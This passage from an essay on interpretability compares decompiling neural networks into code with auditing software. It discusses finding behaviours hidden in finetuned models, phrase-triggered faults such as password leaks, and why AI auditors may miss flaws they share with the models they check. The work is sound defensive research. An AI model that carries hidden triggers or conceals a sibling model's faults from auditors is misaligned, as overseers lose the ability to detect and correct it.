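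This may also explain why Cammarata's and Hilton's percentages differ so much. Cammarata counted neuron poles that have a recognizable job, while Hilton's figure describes how much of the model's inner workings people understand. Someone can know what most neurons respond to but understand very little of how they combine, like a programmer who has a complete list of a program's variable names but none of its formulas.

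Tests on ordinary text can also make descriptions look more complete than they are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should be judged by how well they predict a model's behavior in new situations. The post suggests testing them on random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that trigger odd behavior, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safety training. It also proposes comparing each explanation's predictions with those one could make just by reading the prompt. This is a good baseline because some predictions are easy to make without the explanation, such as that the model's next word after "an" will start with a vowel.

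Even how to divide a network into parts is unclear. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is. In software, the programmer has already divided the code into functions, but two decompilers could divide the same network differently and both match its outputs.

### Searching instead of reading

These gaps matter less if nobody intends to read the whole program. An engineer who wants to know how a large codebase handles passwords can find the relevant functions and ignore the rest, because most functions can't affect passwords and software tools can often prove this by tracing where the data goes. It is much harder to show that a component of a transformer is irrelevant, because every component adds its output to a residual stream that all later layers read.

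An auditor can still find things by searching. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped auditors find behaviors that researchers had hidden in the finetuned model. Software engineers similarly review only the lines that changed between two versions, which makes a huge program manageable if the earlier version was trustworthy.

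A search can't yet provide evidence that something is absent. If the readable parts cover a small share of a model's behavior, failing to find a line that leaks passwords is little evidence that the model wouldn't leak them. An auditor who needs that assurance needs a complete program, even if nobody reads most of it.

### Running the program instead of the network

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more radical use for extracted code. Developers would train a network, have AI tools extract its knowledge and algorithms as ordinary code, and run that code only if it came with a formal proof that it met a specification. Michaud and colleagues' proof for their extracted addition program was a very small example of this approach.

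The proposal has an advantage over auditing. If developers run the program instead of the network, an auditor can examine the system that will act, and differences between the program and the network can no longer hide anything. Faithfulness then matters only because a poor copy would be less capable. The program doesn't have to be readable, because a small, trusted proof checker can verify each step of a proof that an untrusted AI found, however long the proof is.

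But people would still have to write and understand the specification. It is easy to state formally that "the output is the input in sorted order", but nobody knows how to do the same for "the answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon". Some useful properties are easy to specify, such as that a system never sends data to an address outside an approved list. But developers could enforce that one without decompiling the network, by putting it behind a small verified filter that blocks every other address. Extracted code adds to what a filter can do only when the property concerns how the system makes its decisions, and those properties are usually the hardest to specify.

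Developers would also need a reason to give up the network. If the program left out rarely used knowledge, or needed as much compute as weight-sparse models do, it would be at a commercial disadvantage. The proposal looks most practical for small networks with precise requirements, such as controllers for vehicles or machinery. Even for these, there is an alternative to decompiling, because Katz and colleagues proved properties of their aircraft networks directly from the weights.

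### AI readers

Nobody will read 40 billion lines, so AI models would have to do most of the reading. They already write many of the descriptions researchers rely on, including those used by Tigges and colleagues. Shilov and colleagues, who used a language model to sort their neuron groups into categories, warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad.

Tigges and colleagues checked one AI's descriptions with another AI. This isn't circular, though it might seem so, because the network's actual activations determine whether a description is right. If a description predicts that a neuron will fire on a passage, running the network shows whether it does. A faulty judge could make a good description look bad, but it would have trouble making a bad description predict new activations accurately.

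This kind of checking works less well for omissions. If an AI reader reports that the model leaks a password whenever a message contains a certain phrase, anyone can test the claim by typing the phrase. If the reader reports that the model has no such fault, there is no comparable test. People could recheck a random sample of the reader's work, but even if they found no mistakes in 3,000 lines, up to about 0.1 percent of the lines could still be wrong. In a program of 40 billion lines, that is 40 million lines, and a hidden behavior might need only a few of them.

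Developers could measure this weakness by planting known faults in copies of a model and counting how many the AI reader finds. The result would apply only to faults similar to the planted ones. Using several readers would help if they made different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text may miss the same things. A reader from the same family as the model it examines could also share the fault it is supposed to find. A formal proof would remove the need to trust the reader, but proofs that link an explanation to trained weights exist only for very small networks. An AI reader is therefore much easier to trust when it reports a specific fault than when it reports that there are none.
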